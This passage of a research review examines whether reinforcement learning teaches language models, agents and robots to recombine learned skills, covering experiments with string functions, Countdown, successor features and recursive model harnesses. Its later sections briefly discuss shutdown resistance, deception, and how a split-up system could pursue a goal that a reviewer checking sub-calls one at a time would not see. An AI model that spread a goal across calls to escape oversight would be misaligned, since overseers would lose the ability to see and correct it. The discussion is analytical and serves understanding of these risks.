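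One can solve either sort of problem by working through the operations forwards from the start or backwards from the result, but it is much easier to begin from whichever is known. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught one model to work forwards, another to work backwards and a third to do either at random, using problems with two to five operations. They then trained all three with RL on problems with six to nine operations.

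| Methods learned before RL | Accuracy on 6 to 9 operations before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods improved mainly because it learned which one to use for which problems. The other two models improved only on problems that suited the method they knew, and neither discovered the method it lacked. RL can thus teach a model when to use a skill, which a system that recombines skills needs to know. The model may have chosen between the methods with a simple rule based on the problem's wording, without comparing the results each would produce.

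Krishnamurthy and colleagues also joined several problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. RL on chains of three to five problems produced large gains if the earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL produced no gain, although the model could solve the individual problems. They note that this result is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned from RL even though it had seen no combinations in its first stage of training.

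He and colleagues compared RL on single skills with RL on composed tasks. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the tasks involved operations on stored data, such as the insertions and deletions described earlier. They trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on lengths up to 30. Length is the initial size of the data and, for composed tasks, also the number of operations.

When the chain repeated one skill, RL on single insertions helped only slightly, while RL on chains of insertions helped much more. When insertions and deletions alternated at random, training on single operations gave little or no benefit on the chains. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, showed the same pattern. The model trained on single operations also stayed close to its original accuracy however often the problem switched between skills, so it had apparently not learned to switch.

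The hardest tasks required the model to split a list in half repeatedly, calculate totals and other summaries for each part, and merge the results. All the models were nearly perfect at the individual steps, but after RL on those steps alone, accuracy on the whole task soon fell almost to zero as the lists grew. Models trained with RL on the whole task did much better, though their accuracy also fell sharply on longer lists.

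Training on composed tasks generally preserved or improved performance on single skills. A composed task begins with a single-skill step, and a mistake there usually ruins the answer, so a model can't do well on the whole task without doing well on that step. But a model can do well on single steps and still fail the whole task, as He and colleagues prove with a hypothetical model that can add the next number to any list from 1 upwards, except that it always fails to add 30 to the list from 1 to 29. It gets 29 of the 30 separate insertions right but fails every time it has to build the whole list from 1 to 30.

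This problem differs from the accumulation of random errors. A composed task takes the model through a particular series of intermediate states, some of which may be rare in single-skill practice. When two branches are ready to work on, the model must also choose which to do first, and single-step practice never requires this choice.

Composed training did not make up for a missing skill. Accuracy rose only modestly on He and colleagues' tests of calculation in several dimensions and of translating a story into a data problem.

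### Why the results differ

Qu proposes that whether RL teaches a model to combine skills depends on two things: whether the model can carry out each step on its own, and whether it already produces complete solutions often enough for RL to reward some.

To separate these, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 52718 into 27185. The other adds three to the first digit, starting again from 0 after 9, so 27185 becomes 57185. Three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, learned both operations almost perfectly. Qu then asked them to carry out sequences of two to four operations that included both. None solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each problem.

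The same RL procedure then had very different results depending on how many mixed sequences the models had seen in supervised training. These are their success rates on a single attempt.

| Mixed examples before RL | Qwen3-1.7B: before and after RL | Gemma-3-1B: before and after RL | Qwen2.5-1.5B: before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
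| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Gemma, a model from Google, improved without any mixed examples. Before RL began, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, and these few successes were apparently enough for RL to start improving it.

Qu's account largely reconciles the findings of Yuan and colleagues with those of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. Yuan's team trained on pairs of functions, which their model could often solve given enough attempts. Krishnamurthy's team trained on chains of three to five problems. Without examples of shorter chains, their model may never have produced a correct solution for RL to reinforce. Abdulsalam and colleagues made 60 per cent of their RL problems solvable by single contractions, so their model also produced correct solutions that RL could reinforce.

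A rough calculation shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose a model knows every function perfectly but passes the result of one function to the next correctly only once in 50 tries. A two-function problem requires one such pass, so the model has a 28 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. A three-function problem requires two passes, which reduces the chance to about 0.6 per cent. But if practice on pairs teaches the model to pass results correctly 80 per cent of the time, it will solve 64 per cent of three-function problems without having trained on any.

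So the two sides of the dispute over RL may both be partly right. At each stage, RL makes the model more likely to do something it already did occasionally. After enough stages, the model can do things it would almost never have done at the start. One could call the result an amplified ability when looking at a single stage, or a new ability when looking at the whole process.

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on facts about invented people. Some questions required only facts the model had memorized, some required only facts given with the question, and composed questions required both. For example, the model might be told that Amina Khan is now chief editor of a magazine and asked for the occupation of her business partner, whom it would have to remember.

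Supervised training on composed questions gave 90 per cent accuracy on familiar question patterns but only 18 per cent on patterns that included a relation missing from the training questions. Cheng and colleagues then compared models that had similar scores on composed questions before RL. Models that had reached those scores by training on a small number of composed questions gained almost nothing from RL, while the model that had learned to use each source of facts separately nearly doubled its accuracy. Models that had learned to use only one source did not generalize well after the same RL.

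Cheng and colleagues recommend teaching the separate skills first. Their separate skills were already quite elaborate, which may be why this advice seems to contradict the finding that practice with separate skills is not enough. Questions about memorized facts and questions about supplied facts both required chains of two to five facts, so the model had practised carrying a result from one step to the next and only had to learn to switch between sources. Even before RL, it answered 24 to 35 per cent of the composed questions correctly, a much easier start than Qu's models had.

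In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused Yuan's string functions and varied what the model practised at each stage. After supervised training on three-function problems, the model had 4.8 per cent accuracy on new four-function combinations. RL on single functions raised this to 14.8 per cent, while the same amount of RL on three-function problems raised it to 42.6 per cent.

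In another experiment, they left a third of the functions out of the RL training. Adding these back individually improved accuracy on longer combinations only slightly, but adding them back as parts of combinations restored much of the lost accuracy. They found the same for routing, their term for choosing which earlier results to pass to a later step. A model that has always passed on the latest result needs training on combinations that require an older one.

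The model also did best on new combinations of functions when supervised training and RL had no combinations in common. It did worst when supervised training had already covered every combination used in RL, presumably because it could repeat what it had memorized. But supervised training still had to include every function. When Kong and colleagues left four out of that stage, accuracy on new three-function problems after RL fell from 55 to 36 per cent, although RL used all the functions.

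A model that succeeds with a combination of skills may still be unable to use each skill separately. In one of Qu's experiments, the models learned the first operation separately but were trained on the second only within 300 mixed sequences. Before RL, they sometimes used the second operation correctly within a sequence but almost always failed to carry it out by itself. After RL, they solved between 17 and 40 per cent of new sequences. Kong's models, by contrast, did well on single functions despite being trained only on combinations, perhaps because each function had appeared in many different combinations.

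### Closer to ordinary tasks

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion weights, far smaller than the strongest models of 2026. A small model's failure to combine two operations on five digits is therefore weak evidence of what the strongest models can do. The artificial skills are also easier to separate than the skills needed to write a proof or repair a program.

In a pilot study on a more practical task, He and colleagues trained a model to turn a user's request into calls to other programs. Training on requests that needed one call did not transfer well to requests that needed several, but training on requests that needed several worked well for both. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) make harder problems for RL by joining existing ones whose answers a program can check, so developers don't have to write every composed task by hand.

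Kong and colleagues looked for signs of recombination in solutions to 643 math problems by two versions of Qwen3-4B. They labelled the skill used at each step, such as setting up an equation or splitting a problem into cases. The version with more RL used a wider variety of short sequences of skills. We would expect this if RL had made the skills easier to recombine, but it doesn't establish that the new sequences caused better answers.

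Nearly all the artificial tasks also specify what to combine. The string problems name the functions and their order, and He's problems list the operations one by one. A model can solve them by following instructions accurately, which is hard over 30 steps but doesn't require much of what the cook with the broken oven had to do. The grammar and arithmetic problems leave a little more open, since the model has to choose which piece to contract or which direction to work in. Countdown leaves the most open, because the puzzle gives only the numbers and the target. Even the model trained on pairs of string functions solved only about 6 per cent of Countdown puzzles with four numbers.

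## How the right combination is found, and how much search that takes

Ten skills can form a million different six-step sequences, and a system can have all ten skills without knowing which sequence to use. Most of the artificial problems in the training experiments specify the sequence, but ordinary tasks rarely do.

The amount of search depends on how well a system recognizes which skills are plausible and how early it can check its work. Choosing among ten skills at each of six steps gives a million possible sequences. If the system can narrow the choice to two skills at each step, only 64 sequences remain. If it can instead tell after each step whether it is still on the right path, it needs at most 60 trials, ten for each step.

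### Four ways of choosing

| Way of choosing | Example from the kitchen | Is it search? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the task type | Raw meat and a hot pan prompt the cook to brown the meat | No |
| Following a learned decomposition | The cook always splits a roast dinner into meat, vegetables and gravy | No |
| Trying and checking | The cook seasons a spoonful of sauce, tastes it and tries again | Yes |
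| Comparing predicted outcomes | The cook works out what poaching, slicing and browning would each do to the chicken | Yes |

Real systems mix these methods. A cook who has split dinner into three parts still has to recognize what each part needs. A harness can also split the task into parts, so that the language model doesn't have to.

Trying combinations of skills and checking the results counts as search only while the system can still discard a failed attempt, as a cook can throw out a spoonful of sauce that tastes wrong.

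What the system searches through also matters. A language model working on an equation may search over solutions in text, writing down a candidate, checking it against a condition stated in the problem and crossing it out if it fails. A wrong candidate affects only the text. In a search over states of the world, the system predicts what would happen if it acted, such as whether deleting a file would stop a program or whether a neighbour would object to lending an oven. Both kinds of search can take place in a language model's written reasoning, but only the second requires the system to model the environment in which it acts. Worries about systems that resist shutdown or deceive their makers mainly concern the second kind.

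### Matching skills to steps

A system that chooses by recognition can fail by responding to the wrong cue. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave models examples of two skills in the prompt and asked them to use both. In one task, the model should replace two words with their opposites when an asterisk precedes them, and swap them when a hash sign follows them. "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand", and "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". The right response to "* Rich Humble #" is therefore "Proud Poor". The prompts usually included a few examples with both signs.

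The researchers tested 12 open models, with up to 70 billion weights, on nine tasks of this kind. Extra examples with both signs improved accuracy, but extra examples of the single skills generally reduced it. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and the more examples of opposites they were given, the more likely they were to give only opposites. They seemed to match the signs to similar examples and copy the operation used there.

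Writing out the intermediate result didn't reliably help. Given "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" and then only had to swap the words. But it also took the opposites again, and answered "Respect Grow". It could do both operations but applied one at the wrong step.

Liu and colleagues then labelled every example by its place in the sequence. An example of opposites now showed step 1 and step 2, with question marks for step 3. This gave the best accuracy for 10 of the 12 models. Mixtral, for example, scored 71.2 per cent with the original examples, 77.6 per cent with intermediate results and 87.5 per cent with the labels. They also proved, in a simplified mathematical setting, that such labels can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. The number guaranteed to be enough grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, rather than in proportion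 to it.

The labels helped because they left the model less to choose. The test did not include the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

### A puzzle that requires looking ahead

In Countdown, the number puzzle from the string-function experiments, the player must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing the given numbers, using each number once. Suppose the numbers are 1, 3, 4 and 6 and the target is 24. There are 24 ways to order the numbers, 5 ways to place the brackets and 64 ways to choose the three operations, which makes 7,680 expressions, though many are equivalent.

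Most players will notice at once that 4 × 6 = 24. They then have to use the 1 and the 3 without changing the result, but that would require making 0 or 1 from them, which is impossible.

A learned decomposition works better. To make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6, the player sets aside one number, such as 6, and works out what the other three must make. If the last operation is 6 times something, they must make 4, which they can't. If it is 6 divided by something, they must make a quarter, which they can as 1 − 3 ÷ 4. The only solution is 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) = 24.

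*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree, with the last operation at the root and the two parts it combines as branches. The solution above is right-heavy because the last operation has one number to its left and three to its right. Anyone writing it from left to right has to write "6 ÷" before the part that makes the division sensible.

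Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights were trained with RL on puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, they then solved 68 to 75 per cent of puzzles with five numbers and 41 to 45 per cent of those with six.

In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle built on the shape A ÷ B + C, including its four-number extensions. Before training, the smallest model could already write expressions of this shape, but it rarely did so on puzzles that needed them. After RL on the other shapes, it began to use the missing shape correctly, first with three numbers and then with four. It had mainly been unable to tell when the shape was useful, and it learned this by practicing with other shapes.

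Right-heavy trees remained difficult, especially for the smallest model. For four-number answers whose last operation was a division, these are the percentages that were correct:

| Shape of the answer | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers ÷ one | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Two numbers ÷ two | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| One number ÷ three | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Park and colleagues go further than their figures support when they call this need to look ahead a fundamental barrier to composition. The gap between left-heavy and right-heavy answers was 16 points in the smallest model but only 1 and 3 points in the larger ones. When the last operation was a subtraction, the largest model did slightly better on right-heavy answers. A model can also avoid having to look ahead by calculating 1 − 3 ÷ 4 in its working before it starts to write the answer, so that it finds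 the combination by trying and checking.

The weakness may come partly from the training method. Models that learned Countdown by supervised fine-tuning mastered the shapes in a different order. RL reinforces whatever already succeeds, so it does little to reinforce a shape that rarely succeeds. Park and colleagues found a possible sign of this in Goedel-Prover-V2, a model that writes computer-checked proofs. Among proofs that split into two parts, the harder part came second in 35 per cent of those used for the model's supervised training, but in only 29 per cent of those it wrote for the same problems after RL.

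### When the familiar method doesn't work

In Countdown, the player knows which operations are available. The OMEGA mathematics tests also require a model to find the method. Sun and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on each skill in a pair, then tested it on problems that needed both. It often scored above 69 per cent on the separate skills. On the combined problems it usually gained a few points or nothing, and it gained nothing on those that joined common divisors with the roots of polynomials. It gained more, 7.5 and 15 points, on two pairs of closely related skills. These scores date from June 2025.

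On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. RL lowered accuracy on one task, finding the rank of a matrix (how many of its rows are independent). On problems for which the usual method was unsuitable, accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 40 per cent after the model was trained with RL on problems that suited that method.

The accuracy of larger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, also fell to near zero on the hardest versions of many problems. More attempts didn't help with the hardest problems about distributing letters among containers. A standard algorithm could solve one of these by tracking only 36 intermediate states, so the models had enough room for the calculation but didn't find the method. Extra search could even lead to wrong answers. In roughly 38 per cent of wrong responses to the easiest problems, the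 model had reached the right answer and then rejected it.

A few months later, *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reported better results, this time in programming rather than mathematics. One group of tasks came from Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots, rewritten in a programming language that no model could have seen. Qwen3-4B solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each, so ordinary RL had no success to reinforce. The researchers first rewarded the model for each check its program passed, and only later required it to pass them all. For about 450 further training steps, it still failed more than 99 per cent of the time. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved every problem.

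Partial credit helped because the model could find part of a solution and keep it while working on the rest. Checking each step reduces a million sequences to 60 trials for the same reason. The study also found solid gains on problems that recombine learned skills, but problems that needed a new insight remained hard. In one recombination test, a model that has practised simulating a ball in a rotating box and, separately, a rotating object has to simulate both rotations at once.

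Later scores on OMEGA are higher but harder to interpret. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* lists an overall score of 50.8 per cent for Olmo 3-Think, a model with 32 billion weights, but doesn't separate the kinds of problem. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports results for a model with 7 billion weights on problems that combine or transform skills. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 45.4 per cent when its supervised training had shown varied strategies, and 39.4 per cent when the training examples had been similar to one another. Its RL training had included other problems from the same pool, so this was a less demanding test than the original. The result still suggests that a model with more strategies to choose from is more likely to find one that works.

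### How practice replaces search

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) measured how much search a model does before and after RL. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on logic puzzles and tested it on hard olympiad mathematics, which this stage of its training did not include. They also trained a classifier to label each passage of the model's written reasoning, for example as a calculation, a check, a hypothesis or a return to an earlier point.

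Before training on puzzles, the model solved 16 per cent of olympiad problems at least once in 32 attempts. Supervised training on worked puzzles raised that share to 23 per cent, and RL on puzzles raised it to 29 per cent. After RL, the longest run of calculating and checking in each solution about doubled, but the model searched less. Hypotheses fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per solution, and returns to an earlier point fell from 0.41 to 0.08. On the puzzles, hypotheses and returns each fell by at least 95 per cent, while the model solved more puzzles.

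The researchers suggest that the model had become better at recognizing the right approach, so considering others no longer increased its reward. But searching was still useful on unfamiliar problems. When Maniparambil and colleagues added a reward for correct solutions that the earlier model would have been unlikely to write, the model again proposed hypotheses and backtracked more often, and it solved 36 per cent of the olympiad problems. Both behaviours were especially common in its solutions to problems that the other versions had failed to solve.

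How much search a task requires depends partly on the system's training. A model that has practised similar problems may solve a new one with almost no search, while a model that hasn't may need a long search.

### Comparing values without looking ahead

A method from reinforcement learning lies between recognition and full planning. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent whose surroundings stay the same while its goal changes. The agent has already learned several policies, each for a different goal, and has to use them for a new goal.

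The method describes each outcome by a list of features, such as the numbers of apples and pears collected. A goal is a list of weights, w, that says how much each feature is worth. For each policy i, the agent learns ψᵢ(s, a), the total of each feature it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows policy i from then on. These totals are called successor features. Their value under a new goal is

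Qᵢ(s, a) = ψᵢ(s, a) · w

which means multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the results. The agent then chooses

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

In generalized policy improvement, the agent gives each action the highest value it would have under any of the old policies, then takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose a robot passes through two storerooms and can empty one shelf in each. In the first room, the left shelf holds three apples and the right shelf one pear. In the second, the left shelf holds one apple and the right shelf three pears. The robot has learned one policy for collecting apples, which always goes left, and one for collecting pears, which always goes right. In the first room, its successor features are as follows:

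| First move | If it then follows the apple policy | If it then follows the pear policy |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 apples | 3 apples, 3 pears |
| Right | 1 apple, 1 pear | 4 pears |

A new order arrives in which every fruit is worth one point, so w = (1, 1). Going left is now worth 4 or 6 points and going right is worth 2 or 4, so the robot goes left. In the second room, the left shelf is worth 1 point and the right shelf 3, so it goes right. It leaves with six pieces of fruit, while either old policy would have collected four.

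The robot has combined two learned skills in a way it never practised. In the first room, it compared four predicted values based on earlier experience, without working through what it might do in the second room. With ten actions and five policies, an agent of this kind compares 50 values at each step, whereas an agent that examined every sequence of six actions would consider a million sequences. Bagot notes that researchers sometimes see successor features as a middle ground between RL with a model of the environment and RL without one.

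Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored totals are accurate, the combined policy does at least as well on the new task as any of the old ones. They also prove a limit on how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. This limit grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights the agent has practised, so the guarantee is weak for a goal unlike any earlier one. In one experiment, they trained a simulated robot arm to reach four of 12 targets, and its performance also improved on the other eight. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extended the method to more complex tasks and reported that it produced good policies for new tasks "almost instantaneously".

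The agent can still miss the best option if none of its old policies leads there. Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, used this limitation to study how people choose. In their game, 38 participants chose among four cities. Each city held fixed numbers of three kinds of gem, and the price of each kind changed from trial to trial. During training, two cities were always the best choices. One held 120, 50 and 110 gems, and the other held 60, 200 and 20. When new prices of 1, −1 and 1 appeared, the first city was worth 120 − 50 + 110 = 180 and the second was worth −120. A third city, which had been a poor choice in training, was now worth 200.

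Someone who compared all four cities would have switched to the third. On 69 per cent of the trials with new prices, people instead chose one of the two cities that had been best before, and on those trials they picked the better of the two 93 per cent of the time. This pattern is what generalized policy improvement predicts for an agent that has stored only its best policies. Participants had chosen each of the other cities on only about 6 per cent of training trials, so some may not have remembered what those cities held. Either way, people did quite well on new tasks by comparing a few familiar options.

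### Whether the chooser is a consequentialist

Someone who thinks that hard tasks require consequentialist reasoning can accept all this and argue that the reasoning happens when the skills are chosen. On this view, even if every step is a familiar skill, something has to choose the skills, and to choose well it has to know what using them will lead to.

This is correct for the fruit-collecting robot. It predicts what each option will yield and ranks the results by a goal, which is consequentialist reasoning as defined here. But its predictions cover only apples and pears. It can't take account of a person who might switch it off, because no feature represents that person. It also has no lasting goal, since the next order replaces the weights.

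The objection doesn't hold for a system that chooses by recognition. In *Learning to Compose Skills*, Sahni, Tejani and colleagues (2017) built an agent for a game like Pac-Man from six skills: collecting and evading objects of each of three colours. A small network learned to blend the internal signals of two skills into one policy, so that the agent could, for example, collect a blue object while evading a green one. The agent had some success with pairs it had never practised. The design doesn't require the network to list alternatives and compare their outcomes. The researchers also supplied the right skills and specified how to combine them, so the network didn't have to find them.

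A controller that picked one trained skill at each step never learned to evade two enemies at once, because running from one could mean running into the other. A controller limited to one skill at a time can therefore fail because of that limit, however well it predicts.

A system can't make every choice by comparing outcomes. It has to come up with options before it can compare them, and it has to decide how long to go on comparing. If those choices also required comparisons, it would never begin. Any practical planner therefore relies at some point on learned responses that produce a few options. A Countdown player who thinks of dividing 6 by a quarter hasn't compared that idea with the thousands of other possible expressions.

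Solving the puzzle by trying expressions and checking them could be called consequentialist reasoning, but it is a borderline case. The player works out what each expression would give and compares it with the target, so the reasoning is about arithmetic and, like a chess program's search, doesn't involve the outside world. The same procedure becomes reasoning about the world when it is used to check a plan, because that requires predicting what machines or people will do.

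A system most needs to predict outcomes when nothing in the situation points to the right skill and mistakes are serious or impossible to undo, because recognition is then unreliable and trial and error is too risky. The cook can taste a spoonful of sauce but can't find out whether the chicken is safe by serving it to the guests. If there is no familiar rule to follow, such as a thermometer reading that means the meat is done, the cook has to work out what is likely to happen.

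## Recombination in agent systems and robots

A model that chooses its next step by recognition does best when the situation looks familiar. If the harness splits a new task into pieces that each resemble something the model can already do, no single call involves anything very new.

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) describe such a task as "locally in-distribution". The task as a whole may be unlike anything in training, but each call gives the model an input it can handle reliably.

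Many harnesses instead add every action and result to one running record and show the model the whole record at each step. As the record grows, it looks less like the model's training data, and the model starts to fail at steps it could do in isolation.

### A model that hands out parts of its input

Zhang and colleagues mainly study a harness called the recursive language model (RLM), which works like this:

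1. The harness stores the input, which may be very long, as a variable in a Python session. The first call to the model, called the root, receives the question and the length of the input, but not the input itself.
2. The root writes short programs that print a few lines of the input, search it or cut it into pieces.
3. A program can send each piece, with an instruction, to another call of the same model. These sub-calls see only their own instruction and piece.
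4. The answers come back as values in the program, which can count or sort them. The root looks at a sample of the results, then continues or submits an answer.

In one task, the model received a list of general-knowledge questions and had to say which of two kinds of answer, such as a place or a person, was more common. For a training list of 787 questions, the root wrote a program that split the list into batches of 20, had sub-calls label the questions, and counted the labels. This took 41 sub-calls. For a test list of 6,374 questions, it wrote essentially the same program and used 321 sub-calls. The root never read either list in full, and each sub-call still had about 20 questions to label.

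Zhang and colleagues used RL to train an open Qwen model with 30 billion weights on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. For the RLM, they trained only on what the root wrote. They compared it with the bare model, which read the whole input at once, and with two other harnesses. Pi is a coding agent that works through a terminal and can give jobs to helper agents. The code-only harness lets the model write programs but not make sub-calls. These are the scores, out of 1, on the long versions after training on a mixture of all six short ones:

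| Task | Times longer | Bare model | Pi | Code only | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding passages in a long text | 64 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Tracing links in a graph | 2–8 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Varied questions about long documents | 8 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparing how common two labels are | 8 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Listing pairs of matching items | 4 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
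| Picking the best of many answers | 16 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Training on short tasks raised the RLM's average score on long tasks from 0.22 to 0.68, but raised the bare model's only from 0.20 to 0.24. Part of the difference arose because the longest texts had millions of tokens and didn't fit in the bare model's context window. But the bare model also did much worse on the pair-listing task, whose inputs had only about 32,000 tokens and fit easily.

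The code-only harness did well when a program could solve the whole task. For example, one line of code can find every node that links to a given node in a graph of any size. But no simple program can tell whether the answer to a trivia question is a place or a person. A language model has to read each question, and without sub-calls the root model had to read them all.

Pi could call helpers, but it learned strategies that worked only on short inputs, such as having helpers read fixed portions of the data or writing out long lists by hand. Zhang and colleagues also limited Pi to 100 helper calls per attempt on at least four of the tasks, which may explain some of its failures.

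They derive a lower limit on how well an RLM will do on new tasks. If the best possible score is 1, it is

score on new tasks ≥ 1 − e₁ − e₂ − e₃

where e₁ is the shortfall on the training tasks, e₂ measures how differently the root behaves on the new tasks, and e₃ measures how much the results of the root's programs change on the new data. With values of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, the system would score at least 0.8. Pi shows why e₃ matters. In one example, Pi's root acted almost exactly as it had on a shorter list, with a similarity of 0.92 by word counts. It had scored 1 on the short list and scored 0 on the long one.

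The RLM also carried methods from one subject to another. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained it to find texts with a similar writing style and tested it on finding analogous mathematics problems. In another, they trained it on opinions in tweets and tested it on errors in chatbot transcripts. The root could reuse its way of dividing the work and leave the subject matter to the sub-calls. The RLM improved more on the new subjects than the bare model or the other harnesses did, although the bare model had improved about as much as the RLM on the training subjects.

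### Teaching a model how to split a task

The benefit was much smaller when the new tasks needed a different way of dividing the work. On eight harder benchmarks, the same kind of training on short tasks raised the 30-billion-weight model's average score in the RLM from 15.3 to 22.3 out of 100. This was about the same as the 22.6 the model scored by itself. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 30.5 by itself and 46.1 in the RLM, and the training raised its RLM score to 48.5.

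Zhang and colleagues therefore directly taught the stronger model suitable ways to divide tasks. For each benchmark, they had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples, propose a program for solving them and build artificial tasks that the same program would solve. In some of these tasks, prepared answers replaced the sub-calls, so practice required fewer model calls. They then produced RLM-27B by supervised fine-tuning on about 9,500 worked examples, most of which showed the root's work. It scored 58.5 on average, 12.4 points (26.9 per cent) more than before, while using about a third as many turns and half as many tokens. It used sub-calls in 97 per cent of attempts, up from 43 per cent.

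The average gain was 18.5 points on the five benchmarks where many or all of the test questions shared a run of 13 words with the instructions in the artificial tasks, but only about 2 points on the three where none did. One of those three left little room for improvement, and the model hadn't memorized the answers, since the data in the artificial tasks were different. Still, the 26.9 per cent is better evidence that a model can learn a division someone has worked out for a known kind of task than that it can find one for a new kind.

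A further experiment chained four tasks together, so that each correct answer revealed the next task. RLM-27B succeeded on 97.5 per cent of the tasks in the set they came from, so independent attempts would complete about 90 per cent of chains. When one root worked through all four tasks, it completed 55.2 per cent of chains. Zhang and colleagues then trained the model to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the RLM, which raised completion to 77.5 per cent. When the untrained model was told to do the same, it completed 47.2 per cent, fewer than without the instruction. The training did not help the original Qwen model, which was much less reliable on the separate tasks.

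### Where the goal is

A sub-call that labels 20 trivia questions has no information about what the labels are for. The root has the user's question but reads little of the data. In the chains, even the root doesn't have the whole goal at the start, because the program reveals each task only after the model solves the previous one. With hand-offs, each copy solves one task and passes on the next, yet the system as a whole completes all four.

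A system can therefore pursue a goal that no single call represents in full. This makes Drexler's proposal to build advanced AI from limited services look more practical, but also supports the reply that a system built around a model can pursue a goal the model lacks. Someone who checked the sub-calls one at a time might see only requests to label questions.

In all these experiments, the user sets the goal, which changes with the question. A goal that persisted across tasks would need to be stored somewhere more lasting, such as the model's weights, saved notes or the harness code.

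The root call and the sub-calls use the same weights, so if training had given the model a goal of its own, splitting the task wouldn't remove it. Every call might have that goal, though a call with only 20 trivia questions would have little opportunity to act on it. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the system did its tasks, so their results don't show whether the model has such a goal.

### Robots that repeat what they were shown

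A harness can give every call a clean start, but a robot has to start its next skill from wherever the last one left the arm and the objects. Even if the robot has learned both skills, it may never have started the second from that position. Similarly, a cook who has always put the lid on with both hands free may fumble when one hand is holding a hot pan.

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) tested whether four publicly released models of this kind, already trained on a set of simulated household tasks, could recombine skills from their training demonstrations. The models' average success rates ranged from 88.8 to 97.4 per cent on six demonstrated pick-and-place tasks, but from 2.0 to 50.9 per cent on five new combinations of the same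 objects and places.

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, did best of the four on new combinations. In 38 per cent of its attempts at them, though, it completed a demonstrated task that involved the right object but the wrong place. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on the stove, for example, it put the bottle on the rack, as in a demonstration. When Yang and colleagues gave it no instruction, it turned on the stove in one trial and put a bowl on a plate in another.

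They suspect that the models use the picture instead of the instruction. If a scene always leads to the same few tasks in training, a model can do well there while making little use of the instruction. This resembles the shortcut in Lippl and Stachenfeld's experiments, where the context alone predicted most of the training answers.

Yang and colleagues designed a training method, CRAFT, to weaken the shortcut. Suppose a demonstration shows the robot reaching for a blue cube to put on a blue plate. CRAFT keeps the picture but changes the instruction to ask for the red cube. No demonstration shows the right movement for that picture and instruction, but others show the robot picking up a red cube. The model forms separate internal representations of the skill it needs now and of the scene. CRAFT combines the skill representation from the altered example with the scene representation from a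 red-cube demonstration, and trains the model to produce the movement recorded in that demonstration. To do this, the model has to get the right skill from the new instruction even when the picture suggests another.

In simulation, three models learned to put each of four cubes on a plate of the same colour. After ordinary fine-tuning of all their weights, they succeeded on 1 to 8 per cent of attempts at the 12 mixed-colour combinations, compared with 64 to 84 per cent after CRAFT. In a similar test that added pressing a button, the ranges were 0.3 to 1.1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 32 to 63 per cent after CRAFT. On a real robot, CRAFT raised success on new combinations from 9 out of 60 trials to 43 out of 60, while both versions succeeded in 19 out of 20 trials on the demonstrated combinations. The method assumes that the steps always come in the same order and that the demonstrations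 include every skill.

### The hand-over between skills

Yang and colleagues also tried a setup closer to a harness. They trained the models on separate skills, such as picking up the red cube, and then had them carry out the required skills one after another. The models succeeded on only 13 to 26 per cent of new combinations of two skills, and on 0.3 to 6 per cent of those with three.

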